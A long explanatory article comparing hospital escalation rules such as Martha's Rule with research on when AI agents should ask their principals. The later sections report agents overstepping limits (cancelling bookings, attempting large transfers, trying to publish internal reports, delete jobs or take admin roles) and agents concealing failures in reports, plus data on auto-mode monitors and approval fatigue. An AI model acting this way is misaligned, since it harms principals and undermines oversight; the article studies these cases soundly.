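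Doctors sometimes make these decisions without the patient. In the hospital evaluation by Perkins and colleagues, about 18% of recommendations had no record that the patient or family had been involved. Even when doctors talk to the patient, they may not decide together. *Secondary care consultant clinicians’ experiences of conducting emergency care and treatment planning* found that many consultants used the conversation to inform patients of a decision or steer them towards one. Glasgow's form has boxes to confirm that the patient and main carer are aware of the plan, but a patient who is aware of it may still disagree with it.

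Junior doctors may also reset a threshold without a senior's advice. In Brisbane, interns and residents ordered 23% of the changes, consultants ordered 8%, and registrars ordered most of the rest. Crouch and colleagues worry that some doctors alter criteria to avoid a call, though they couldn't determine how often the juniors had consulted someone senior. A hospital could require a consultant to approve each change within a day, as the Scottish hospital does for its treatment plans.

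The most serious risk is that staff read a limit on one treatment as a reason to give less care overall. Some clinicians and care home staff in *Using the Recommended Summary Plan for Emergency Care and Treatment (ReSPECT) in a community setting* (2025) feared that differing interpretations of the plan could lead to poorer treatment. Hospital evidence is more reassuring. *Escalation-related decision making in acute deterioration*, a review of case notes, found that patients with early limits on treatment still received extensive treatment, including catheters and feeding tubes. During the two days in Adelaide, staff made calls for 12.6% of patients with a not-for-resuscitation order and 15.0% of the others, and the two groups were about equally likely to have abnormal readings.

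Perkins and colleagues found no evidence that a recommendation against resuscitation was associated with more harm. But they measured harm with the NHS Safety Thermometer, a survey of common harms such as falls and pressure ulcers, which wouldn't detect a nurse's failure to call. Plans could make that failure less likely by specifying whom to call as well as what to withhold. If a doctor answers "no" to emergency team calls on the Brighton form, for example, the night nurse also needs the name or role of the person who should come instead.

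## What happens when patients and families can call for review themselves?

Under the rules described so far, only staff or a computer can start a review. Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, also lets patients and their relatives call for one. The call goes to a team outside the ward, so it can bring help even when the ward's staff have misjudged the patient or ignored a warning.

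Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas on her bicycle handlebar in 2021. She developed sepsis at King's College Hospital in London and died that August. Her mother had repeatedly warned staff that Martha was getting worse, according to *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026). In 2022 a coroner found that the hospital had not referred her promptly to paediatric intensive care, and that she would probably have survived with a quick referral and the right treatment. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, then campaigned for a way to get help that did not depend on the doctors already treating the patient.

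### The three parts of the rule

Martha's Rule requires hospitals to do three things:

- Staff ask every inpatient at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer.
- Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review, at any hour, if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
- Patients, families and carers can ask for the same review, usually by ringing a number that the hospital advertises on posters.

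The reviewer typically comes from the critical care outreach team. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), callers have no right to a particular test or treatment, and the rule is not a general second-opinion service. The NHS contract requires acute hospitals to have all three parts of the rule in place by 31 March 2027, and emergency departments, maternity units and neonatal units should follow by March 2028.

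*Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* describes the Patient Wellness Scale, which hospitals can use for the daily question. Staff ask "How are you feeling compared to the last time we asked you?" and the patient picks one of five answers, from "much worse" to "much better". In a test with 103 patients, when patients said they felt worse, their wellness ratings were linked to their NEWS at the next observations, 2–6 hours later, and again after 24 hours. The answer may therefore give some advance warning, though the test was small.

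### Who calls, and what reviewers find

The latest total is 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026). Of these, 5,660 (30%) concerned acute deterioration, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 led to another change in treatment, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper. The widely reported figures to February 2026 were 12,301 calls, 4,047 of them about deterioration, and 524 transfers.

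The most recent breakdown by caller is in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

| Caller | Calls to March 2026 | About deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that a month earlier the share for staff was 61%, or 1,080 of 1,781 calls. The share for patients and families together is 28%.

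Reviewers agree with staff more often than with patients and families, which isn't surprising because staff can see the patient's chart and have learnt which changes are dangerous. Staff also have other ways to deal with a late scan or a muddled discharge, while a relative may have only this phone number. Patients who can explain their worry over the phone are probably less ill, on average, than those who are too confused or breathless to ring.

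Relatives made so many more calls than staff that they raised 65% of the cases reviewers classed as deterioration, compared with 27% for staff, so the lower share doesn't make their calls less useful.

Some of the calls come from staff, who already had a way to escalate. Luck's *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* quotes Martha's parents, who see these calls as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' dislike of being challenged still affect care. They are probably right about many of the calls, but some staff may ring simply because it is quicker. In a study of a similar scheme, nurses used the direct line as a shortcut to an urgent review.

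### More calls, and a smaller share about deterioration

The share of calls about deterioration has fallen as the number of calls has grown. The first row below comes from NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025), and the others come from subtracting earlier totals from later ones.

| Period | Calls a month | Share about deterioration | Deterioration calls a month |
|---|---|---|---|
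| September 2024–July 2025 | 508 | 41% | 207 |
| August 2025–March 2026 | 987 | 26% | 257 |
| April–July 2026 | 1,424 | 23% | 331 |

The number of hospital sites in the scheme also rose by half, from 147 to 221. Calls per site therefore nearly doubled, while deterioration calls per site hardly changed. As more people hear of the phone number, they may mostly be using it for less urgent problems.

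This may not be the whole explanation, because the share fell for staff too. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme October 2025* (2025) put the share at 64% for staff and 33% for families. Reviewers may have become stricter about what counts as deterioration, or newer sites may record calls differently. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing releases, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

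The workload is still light. In July 2026, the busiest month so far, there were about eight calls per site, or roughly one for every 900 admissions in England. The emergency teams in MERIT got nearly eight times as many calls per admission.

### How many lives?

In March, NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) described 446 transfers as "potentially life-saving interventions". By May, Luck's headline was that more than 500 lives may have been saved. Neither number is an estimate of lives saved. "Potentially life-saving" seems to be a label for calls that ended in a transfer of care, and nobody has to judge whether the patient would otherwise have died.

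The category is also broader than it sounds. Of the 574 calls in it by March 2026, 200 led to intensive care or high dependency, 38 to another enhanced level of care and 55 to a specialist centre. Another 203 led to a specialist referral or a move to a specialist ward, and hospitals recorded the remaining 78 only as "Other". These are counts of calls, so a patient whose family rang twice can appear twice.

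Even when a patient moves to intensive care after a call, the call may have made no difference. The ward's doctors might have arranged the move an hour later, or the patient might have recovered or died either way. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar ones in hospitals without the rule. The phased introduction left some hospitals without it for about a year, but the first sites had volunteered, so they may have differed from the rest. The protocol for the *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha's Rule* describes an ethnographic study, which is suited to finding out how hospitals use the rule, not how many deaths it prevents.

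If one in ten of the 749 transfers saved a life, Martha's Rule would have saved about 75 people in 23 months. That share is a guess, and the true one could be much higher or close to zero. England had roughly 34 million admissions in that time, so comparing death rates could not reveal a difference of 75 deaths. But each site gets only eight calls a month, so the rule would be worth having even if it saved few people.

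### Patients whose scores were too low to trigger a call

Comparing these calls with early warning scores provides some of the best evidence for a second route. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. For 1,816 of these calls (81%), the score would not have triggered the hospital's standard escalation.

| What happened after the call | Score would have triggered escalation (439 calls) | Score would not have (1,816 calls) |
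|---|---|---|
| Transfer of care | 21% | 14% |
| Other change in treatment | 62% | 55% |
| Advice only | 18% | 31% |

NHS England concludes that the rule is finding patients whose need for treatment a score would have missed. That is probably true of some of the 1,248 low-scoring cases in which care changed. A relative can notice that someone has stopped eating or isn't making sense, even if the breathing rate on the chart is wrong. But some of these low-scoring patients' scores would have risen at the next check, and a ward nurse may already have been worried about others.

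The 81% also doesn't measure the share of deteriorating patients that scores miss, because patients whom scores catch are mostly absent from these figures. When a high score brings a doctor quickly, the family has no reason to ring. Hospitals also set their own definitions of standard escalation, often a visit from the outreach team. At a hospital that sends the team only for a NEWS2 of 7, a patient with a 6 could count as "would not have triggered", even though a 6 also requires an urgent review.

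The 439 patients with high scores are worrying for a different reason, because somebody felt the need to ring even though the rules already required a response. Either nobody had made the required call, or the response had not satisfied the person who rang.

"Deterioration" is loosely defined. Reviewers can count a family's report that the patient seems different as deterioration, and 42% of all deterioration calls up to March 2026 ended with advice and no change in care.

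### Calls about communication

Of the 9,145 calls that reviewers did not class as deterioration, 3,360 (37%) were about communication, including plans for discharge. Another 3,340 were about clinical concerns, such as delays in medication or tests, or the management of a long-term condition. The rest were mostly non-clinical complaints or calls that belonged with another service.

Explaining a discharge date is a poor use of a critical care nurse's time, but a family can't always tell a communication failure from a medical one. If nobody has explained why a patient is suddenly drowsy, the cause may be a new painkiller or a bleed in the brain, and someone has to look at the patient to find out. A delayed antibiotic may also matter a great deal a day later. Counting these calls as mistakes would therefore understate their value, though NHS England's figures don't show how many prevented harm.

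### Condition Help and Ryan's Rule

American hospitals tried the idea almost 20 years earlier. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviewed 35 studies covering 22 such schemes. A Pennsylvania hospital introduced Condition Help, or Condition H, in 2005, and other hospitals copied it. It lets patients and relatives phone the rapid response team directly. Queensland introduced Ryan's Rule in 2013 after the death of Ryan Saunders. Under this rule, the caller rings a government hotline, which contacts the hospital, and the hospital arranges a clinical review.

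| Scheme | Who answers the phone | Who reviews the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Condition Help, Pennsylvania | Rapid response team | Rapid response team |
| Ryan's Rule, Queensland | Government hotline, then a hospital contact | A clinician the hospital chooses |
| Martha's Rule, England | Usually a hospital helpline | A different team, typically critical care outreach |

Queensland's extra steps let someone separate urgent calls from questions about discharge before a clinician leaves another patient. But they also take time and make the message more likely to get lost. The American design avoids both problems, but the emergency team gets more calls that it doesn't need to answer.

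Déom and colleagues found that patients and families made few direct calls, though staff in several countries had expected many more. These calls were only a small part of response teams' work. Déom and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether any of the schemes reduces deaths. Two-thirds of the studies of schemes in use covered only the scheme's introduction or first year, and later studies often reported slow or uncertain responses after a call.

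### Who knows about the number, and who uses it

Call volume is low partly because few people know they can call. Social Care Today's *Over 500 patients received urgent care under Martha's Rule* reports that 32% of the public had heard of Martha's Rule, and that people with a higher education were four times as likely to know of it. Awareness can be far lower on the wards. In *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule*, Jeffrey, Edwards and colleagues (2026) questioned 168 patients and relatives at a hospital in North Wales that had widely advertised a similar service for over two years, and found that 93% did not know it existed.

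In three of the studies that Déom and colleagues reviewed, staff chose whom to tell about the service based partly on how ill or stressed people seemed, or on whether they thought a family would misuse it. In another study, staff were less likely to tell families who didn't speak English.

In the English figures, patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of deterioration calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes, while those from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of episodes. This differs from the findings above, which suggest that well-off, confident families would call most. Poorer patients may be sicker when they come to hospital, in which case they could make more calls and still make too few for their needs. The volunteer hospitals, which produced most of the calls, may also serve poorer areas.

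Ethnic differences were smaller. White patients were slightly over-represented, with 85.0% of calls and 83.7% of episodes, and people in the "Other" ethnic group were under-represented, with 2.0% of calls and 2.9% of episodes. NHS England records these details only when the reviewer confirms deterioration, so nobody can tell from them whether reviewers take some groups' calls less seriously.

Patients and families who know the number may still not call. In 16 of the 31 studies that covered their views, they described anxiety, powerlessness or frustration about speaking up. Some were afraid of damaging their relationship with the staff they depended on, and people in North Wales worried that a call would look like "whistleblowing". In four studies, patients said they would rather have a staff member call for them.

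The daily question should help these patients, because they only have to answer it. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had asked it in 78% of the cases that led to a deterioration call, and the answer prompted 448 of those calls. Care changed after 80% of the 448, compared with 71% of the calls with another cause. But a patient who says "much worse" and doesn't want to ring anyone still needs the ward nurse to act on the answer.

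## How well do AI agents judge when to ask?

Martha's Rule lets a patient's family call for help when the ward's staff see no need for it. An AI agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, often can't step in like this because nobody is watching the work. Unless the agent stops to ask, its principal may not learn of a problem until the task is finished. In tests published in 2026, agents often carried on when they should have asked, and models with the same information differed widely in when they stopped.

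### When is a question worth its cost?

A question takes up some of the principal's time, but a mistake usually costs more. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use these two costs to work out when an agent should ask. If the agent acts, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong times the cost of an error. If it asks, the principal pays the cost of answering. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

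chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose that answering a question takes an agent's principal five minutes and fixing a mistake takes 20. The agent should then ask if it is less than 75% sure of being right. With a 70% chance of being right, acting would take up six minutes of the principal's time on average, so the agent should ask. At 80% the average is four minutes, so it should act. If fixing a mistake took 50 times as long as answering a question, the agent should ask unless it was at least 98% sure.

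An agent that misjudges its chance of success will in effect use a different threshold. If it overestimates that chance by 10 percentage points, it will act whenever the true chance is at least 65%, instead of 75%. At 65%, acting loses seven minutes on average, two more than asking. If it underestimates by 10 points, it will keep asking until the true chance reaches 85%, where acting would lose only three minutes on average. DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

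The rule assumes that the person is always right. If they are right only 90% of the time, asking can also lead to an error, so the threshold in this example falls from 75% to 65%. The rule also treats every question as an equal burden. In practice, the fortieth question of the day may get a less careful answer than the first, much as hospital staff can become slower to respond to alarms.

### Eight models and their thresholds

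DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions and outcomes. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case included a signal of how accurate a prediction was likely to be, such as the statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

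The researchers compared cases with different accuracy signals to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below shows how serious an error would have to be for that threshold to be the right one, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in questions |
|---|---|---|
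| GPT-5-mini | 53% | about 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | about 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | about 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | about 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | about 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | about 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold can exceed 100% because it comes from a straight line fitted to the results. On that line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right.

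The researchers had not told the models what an error cost, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. The differences still matter when choosing a model. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its agent would go from usually asking unless it was about 91% sure to usually acting even when its chances of being right were only slightly above 50%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

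To measure overconfidence, DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal from the prompt and recorded how often each model escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had when the signal indicated 90% accuracy, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). The method is indirect, since a model might also escalate less because the prompt no longer mentions any chance of error. Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comparisons.

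The researchers then tried to correct two of the models. The table shows the share of decisions that were right if an error is four times as bad as a question. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences mean little.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
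| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the signal, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of asking. The trained model then got almost every decision right, even about films, which were not in its training examples. But it had not learned to estimate its own chance of being right. Without the signal, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and only 48–68% of its decisions were right when an error cost four times as much as a question.

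In most real work, nobody gives an agent that estimate. The experiment also used single yes-or-no choices and offered the model the option to escalate each time. An agent on a long task may take hundreds of actions, and it has to notice for itself when to ask about one.

### Handing over partway through

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, tried to get the missing estimate from the model's own output. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Probabilities spread over many tokens can be a sign of uncertainty. Shaikh's software uses such signs to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and updates the estimate as the model works. When the estimate falls too low, the software hands the task to a stronger model rather than a person.

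In a test on 257 programming tasks, the weaker model solved 62.3% alone and the stronger one 80.9%. With the line at 50%, the software handed 37% of the tasks to the stronger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Together they solved 74.7%. Shaikh points out that the pair produced slightly fewer tokens than the weaker model did alone, because the software cut off answers that were going badly. But the stronger model is more than four times as large, so each of its tokens costs more, and the pair would have cost more to run than the weaker model alone.

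The method can't catch errors the model makes confidently. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing answers the same signs of confidence as successful ones. When 30% of failures were changed this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though more tasks needed help. In the real test, the estimate separated successes from failures hardly better than chance early in an answer (an area under the curve of 0.51), and it reached only 0.76 by the end. Handing over early therefore saves work but relies on weaker evidence. Shaikh tested only one pair of small models, with one run of each task.

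### Do agents notice what they haven't been told?

An agent may also be missing a fact that only its principal knows. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 coding and database tasks. One database question was about "quick pit stops" but didn't define "quick". Agents could ask questions of a simulated person, a program that supplied the missing fact only if the question was about one of the gaps. In the table, success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts.

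| Task and model | Success with full information | Success when the agent had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Coding: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

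The fall in success overstates how poorly the agents asked questions, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that independently found each gap 61% of the time would find all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time. The last column is a fairer measure, but the results there are still poor. Even in the best result, the agent missed nearly four in ten gaps, and almost half of the questions Claude Opus 4.6 asked in the database tasks were irrelevant.

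In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could already solve. On one set of tasks, removing two pieces cut Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 100% to 38.7%, and letting it ask a simulated user raised this to 80.6%. With one piece missing, asking raised it only from 60.5% to 73.7%. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to tell when two pieces were missing, but a larger gap may also be easier to notice. They also found that vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out, because agents often picked a file and carried on if the instructions mentioned "the file" without saying which, whereas not mentioning the file at all could prompt a question.

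To avoid rewarding agents that ask about everything, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of the 263 tasks in *AgentAbstain*. In one version, the agent should go ahead. The other has a single change, such as a contradiction or a broken tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a task only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero.

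The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. A model's ability to finish tasks did not predict its restraint well, and in some model families newer versions were better at acting but worse at holding back. Companies have since released newer models, so these scores may be out of date.

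Models held back about as often when the task was to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as when it was only to produce a report (58.5% and 61.8%). A wrong report can do harm too, but an agent that weighed the consequences of a mistake would probably be more careful with actions it couldn't undo.

Language models wrote the tasks and helped mark the answers, which could have introduced errors. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94 of them well designed.

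### Asking too late

In one task Liu and colleagues describe, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before raising the problem. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

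A late answer may be of little use even when no action is irreversible. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at set points in a task, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The table shows success on short tasks using software tools, again counting a task as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

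| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% of the task | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal wastes most of its early work, whereas one that lacks a data source can still make some progress and may find the source itself. In Gulati and colleagues' results for code repair, agents that learned of a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned of it. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these results don't support the paper's claim that after the midpoint, an answer of any kind is worse than none.

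Models rarely asked early when left to choose for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash in none of 100. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gulati and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 asks too much, which is debatable because every task had something missing, although agents could complete some of the tasks without it.

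### Questions and approvals in everyday use

None of these tests involved people using an agent for their own work. The best evidence from real work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

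The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions may have answered questions the agent should have asked. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

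New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of its turns (single stretches of work), and experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

Requiring people to approve every step may not provide much protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take a single action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. Plans may contain more mistakes than single actions, and people may also pay more attention when asked about the direction of the work.

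In a stronger test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. The decline could be due to fatigue, but it could also be that people who click quickly get through more requests.

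Anthropic's auto mode, a separate program that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual users. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

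### Agents that exceeded their authority

Anthropic also describes three cases in which auto mode stopped its own staff's agents from going too far. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down about 2,000 running units of software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third, responding to a request for read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control.

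A better estimate of its own accuracy might not have stopped the agent in these cases. Publishing the report would have made it available, and the administrative role would have given access to billing. The agent could have been 99% sure that its action would work and still lacked permission to take it. The cost rule covers such cases only if it counts the harm from actions that succeed but that the principal never authorised.

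After each block, the agent found a safer way to do the task or checked with the user. All three cases happened inside one company and come from an article promoting auto mode, so they can't show how often agents overstep their instructions. Anthropic also used an AI model to grade user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, because these sessions had looked suspicious enough to flag.

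## How far does the comparison with AI agents hold?

The three agents at Anthropic went too far by taking steps nobody had authorised. A company could require an agent to ask before taking such steps, much as a hospital requires a nurse to call a senior. Hospital experience is a useful guide to writing such a rule, but agents differ from patients and nurses in ways that affect how well the rule would work.

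### An illustration: rules for an office agent

Suppose a small company has an agent that answers email, files documents and pays bills. The rules and numbers here are invented. Under the company's calling criteria, the agent must stop and ask its principal before it:

- deletes anything that nobody could restore;
- pays one recipient more than £1,000 in a week;
- sends a confidential file outside the company;
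- changes who can open a file or use an account.

The company also has a points table for milder features.

| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Regular contact, or none | Contacted once or twice before | New |
| Instruction | Clear | One detail missing | Several details missing, or a contradiction |
| Amount or number of items | Up to twice the usual | Two to five times the usual | More than five times the usual |
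| Undoing the action | The agent can do it | A colleague can do it | Needs outside help, or impossible |

If the total is 0–2, the agent continues. If it is 3 or 4, the agent continues but tells the principal the same day. If it is 5 or more, the agent stops and asks.

The principal tells the agent to pay the invoice for the new chairs. The company has never used the supplier (2 points). Two invoices have arrived with different bank details, one of them possibly from a fraudster, and the principal hasn't said which to pay (1). The amount is £780, about four times the company's usual purchase (1), and only the bank could recover the money (2). The total is 6, so the agent must ask, although the task meets none of the calling criteria. Like the woman who scored 6 two days after her operation, the task has several mildly worrying features but no alarming one.

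The principal then asks the agent to permanently delete last year's draft contracts. The instruction is clear, nobody outside the company is involved and the number of files is normal, so the task scores only 2 points, because the deletion can't be undone. If only the total counted, the agent could go ahead, but the list requires it to ask. A company that used both rules would get a question about each task.

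The principal could settle some cases in advance, as a doctor does by resetting a patient's threshold. She could, for example, let the agent empty a folder of temporary files without asking. But people may find it hard to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of the 140 rules that participants wrote did so, and the other 114 told the agent to ask. These policies blocked less overreach than having people approve actions as they arose, without a policy. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the policies, users had approved 133.

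### Rules that developers have proposed

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule that resembles calling criteria. An agent should escalate if any one of these is true:

- its chance of success is below a set threshold;
- the action is irreversible;
- the cost is more than the agent may spend on its own.

The rule would stop the deletion. It would stop the payment for the chairs only if the company classed bank transfers as irreversible or the agent's estimated chance of success was low enough. That estimate could replace a points total if the agent lowered it for the new supplier, the second invoice and the unusual amount. But DiSorbo and Ju found that models often overestimate their own accuracy. A points table is cruder, but the principal can see where each point came from.

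The rule also doesn't consider whether an agent has the authority to act, which the three agents at Anthropic lacked. In his accompanying advice, Roitman adds tasks outside the agent's defined scope and breaches of a safety rule as reasons to escalate, which would cover such cases.

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, has a similar rule in which any one of several conditions is enough. The first two are low confidence and irreversible effects, and the third is that the agent is stuck in a loop or has taken too many steps. An agent that meets the third condition is more like a patient who isn't improving than one with an alarming reading. This condition would catch an agent that spends a day making no progress without obvious signs of trouble.

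*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, uses a score instead. It rates a whole system before use, so the score determines how much testing the system needs, not when to stop an action. It multiplies a base risk of 1 to 10 by factors for reversibility, transparency and risk to patients. The first two factors run from 1 to 1.5. With equal risk to patients, a system with a base of 2 and the worst ratings on both factors would score 4.5, less than a system with a base of 5 and the best ratings. Multiplication can hide a serious problem behind a low base. *VITAL* also sets minimum risk classes for systems used with or near patients. These serve the same purpose as the NEWS2 rule that a score of 3 for any one vital sign requires a response.

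### Few records of what went wrong

The points in NEWS come from a database that linked vital signs to deaths, but those for the office agent are guesses. Published scores for agents also rely on judgement. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), for instance, a business manager rates an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and a senior risk officer countersigns the rating.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. The reports can show how things go wrong, but not how risky an action is, because they leave out the many times an agent did the same thing without a problem to report. A hospital would face the same limitation if it kept only the charts of patients who died.

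There is also less agreement about what counts as a bad outcome. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models, each playing a different reviewer, label 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this. Still, a principal who cares most about speed and one who cares most about security could reasonably want different thresholds for being consulted.

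Some bad outcomes are clear, such as a payment to a fraudster or a file that someone had to restore from a backup. A company could record these and gradually base the points in its score on them. Rejected requests are far more common but harder to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on doctors' decisions to override it, but it also cites research in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of drug-safety alerts. Some of those overrides may reflect fatigue as much as judgement. Approvals can mislead too, since a tired person may click "yes" to everything.

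### Testing a threshold on past work

An agent's work is easier to record than a patient's condition. Ward staff often forget to write down the breathing rate, but software can log every payment, email and deletion automatically if they all pass through it.

A company with a complete log can test a threshold before using it. Suppose the office agent took 4,000 actions last month, and five of them caused trouble. A threshold of 5 would have produced 60 questions and stopped three of those five actions, while a threshold of 4 would have produced 220 questions and stopped four. The lower threshold would have prevented one more mistake but added 160 questions, which would have taken the principal about 13 hours at five minutes each. These figures are invented too, but the company could calculate its own in an afternoon.

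Hospitals can count calls in old records, as Pankhurst and colleagues did in Birmingham, but they can't go back and treat a patient differently. A company can restart an agent from a saved point in a copy of its systems, give it the answer to a question it never asked, and see whether the work improves. Roitman recommends tools that rerun past work with a changed prompt or model. The copy has to behave like the real systems, though, and a simulated supplier may not react as the real one would.

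Turan tested thresholds on stored scores and found that the software could catch every dangerous action only by also sending almost every safe one to a person. Most of the 125 actions were deliberately ambiguous, disguised or alarming in appearance, so ordinary work should be easier to sort. But the test suggests that thresholds alone won't separate safe actions from dangerous ones in the hardest cases.

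### An agent often reports on itself

A nurse can count a patient's breaths without relying on the patient's opinion of his own breathing, but an AI agent often both does the work and reports how it is going. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures.

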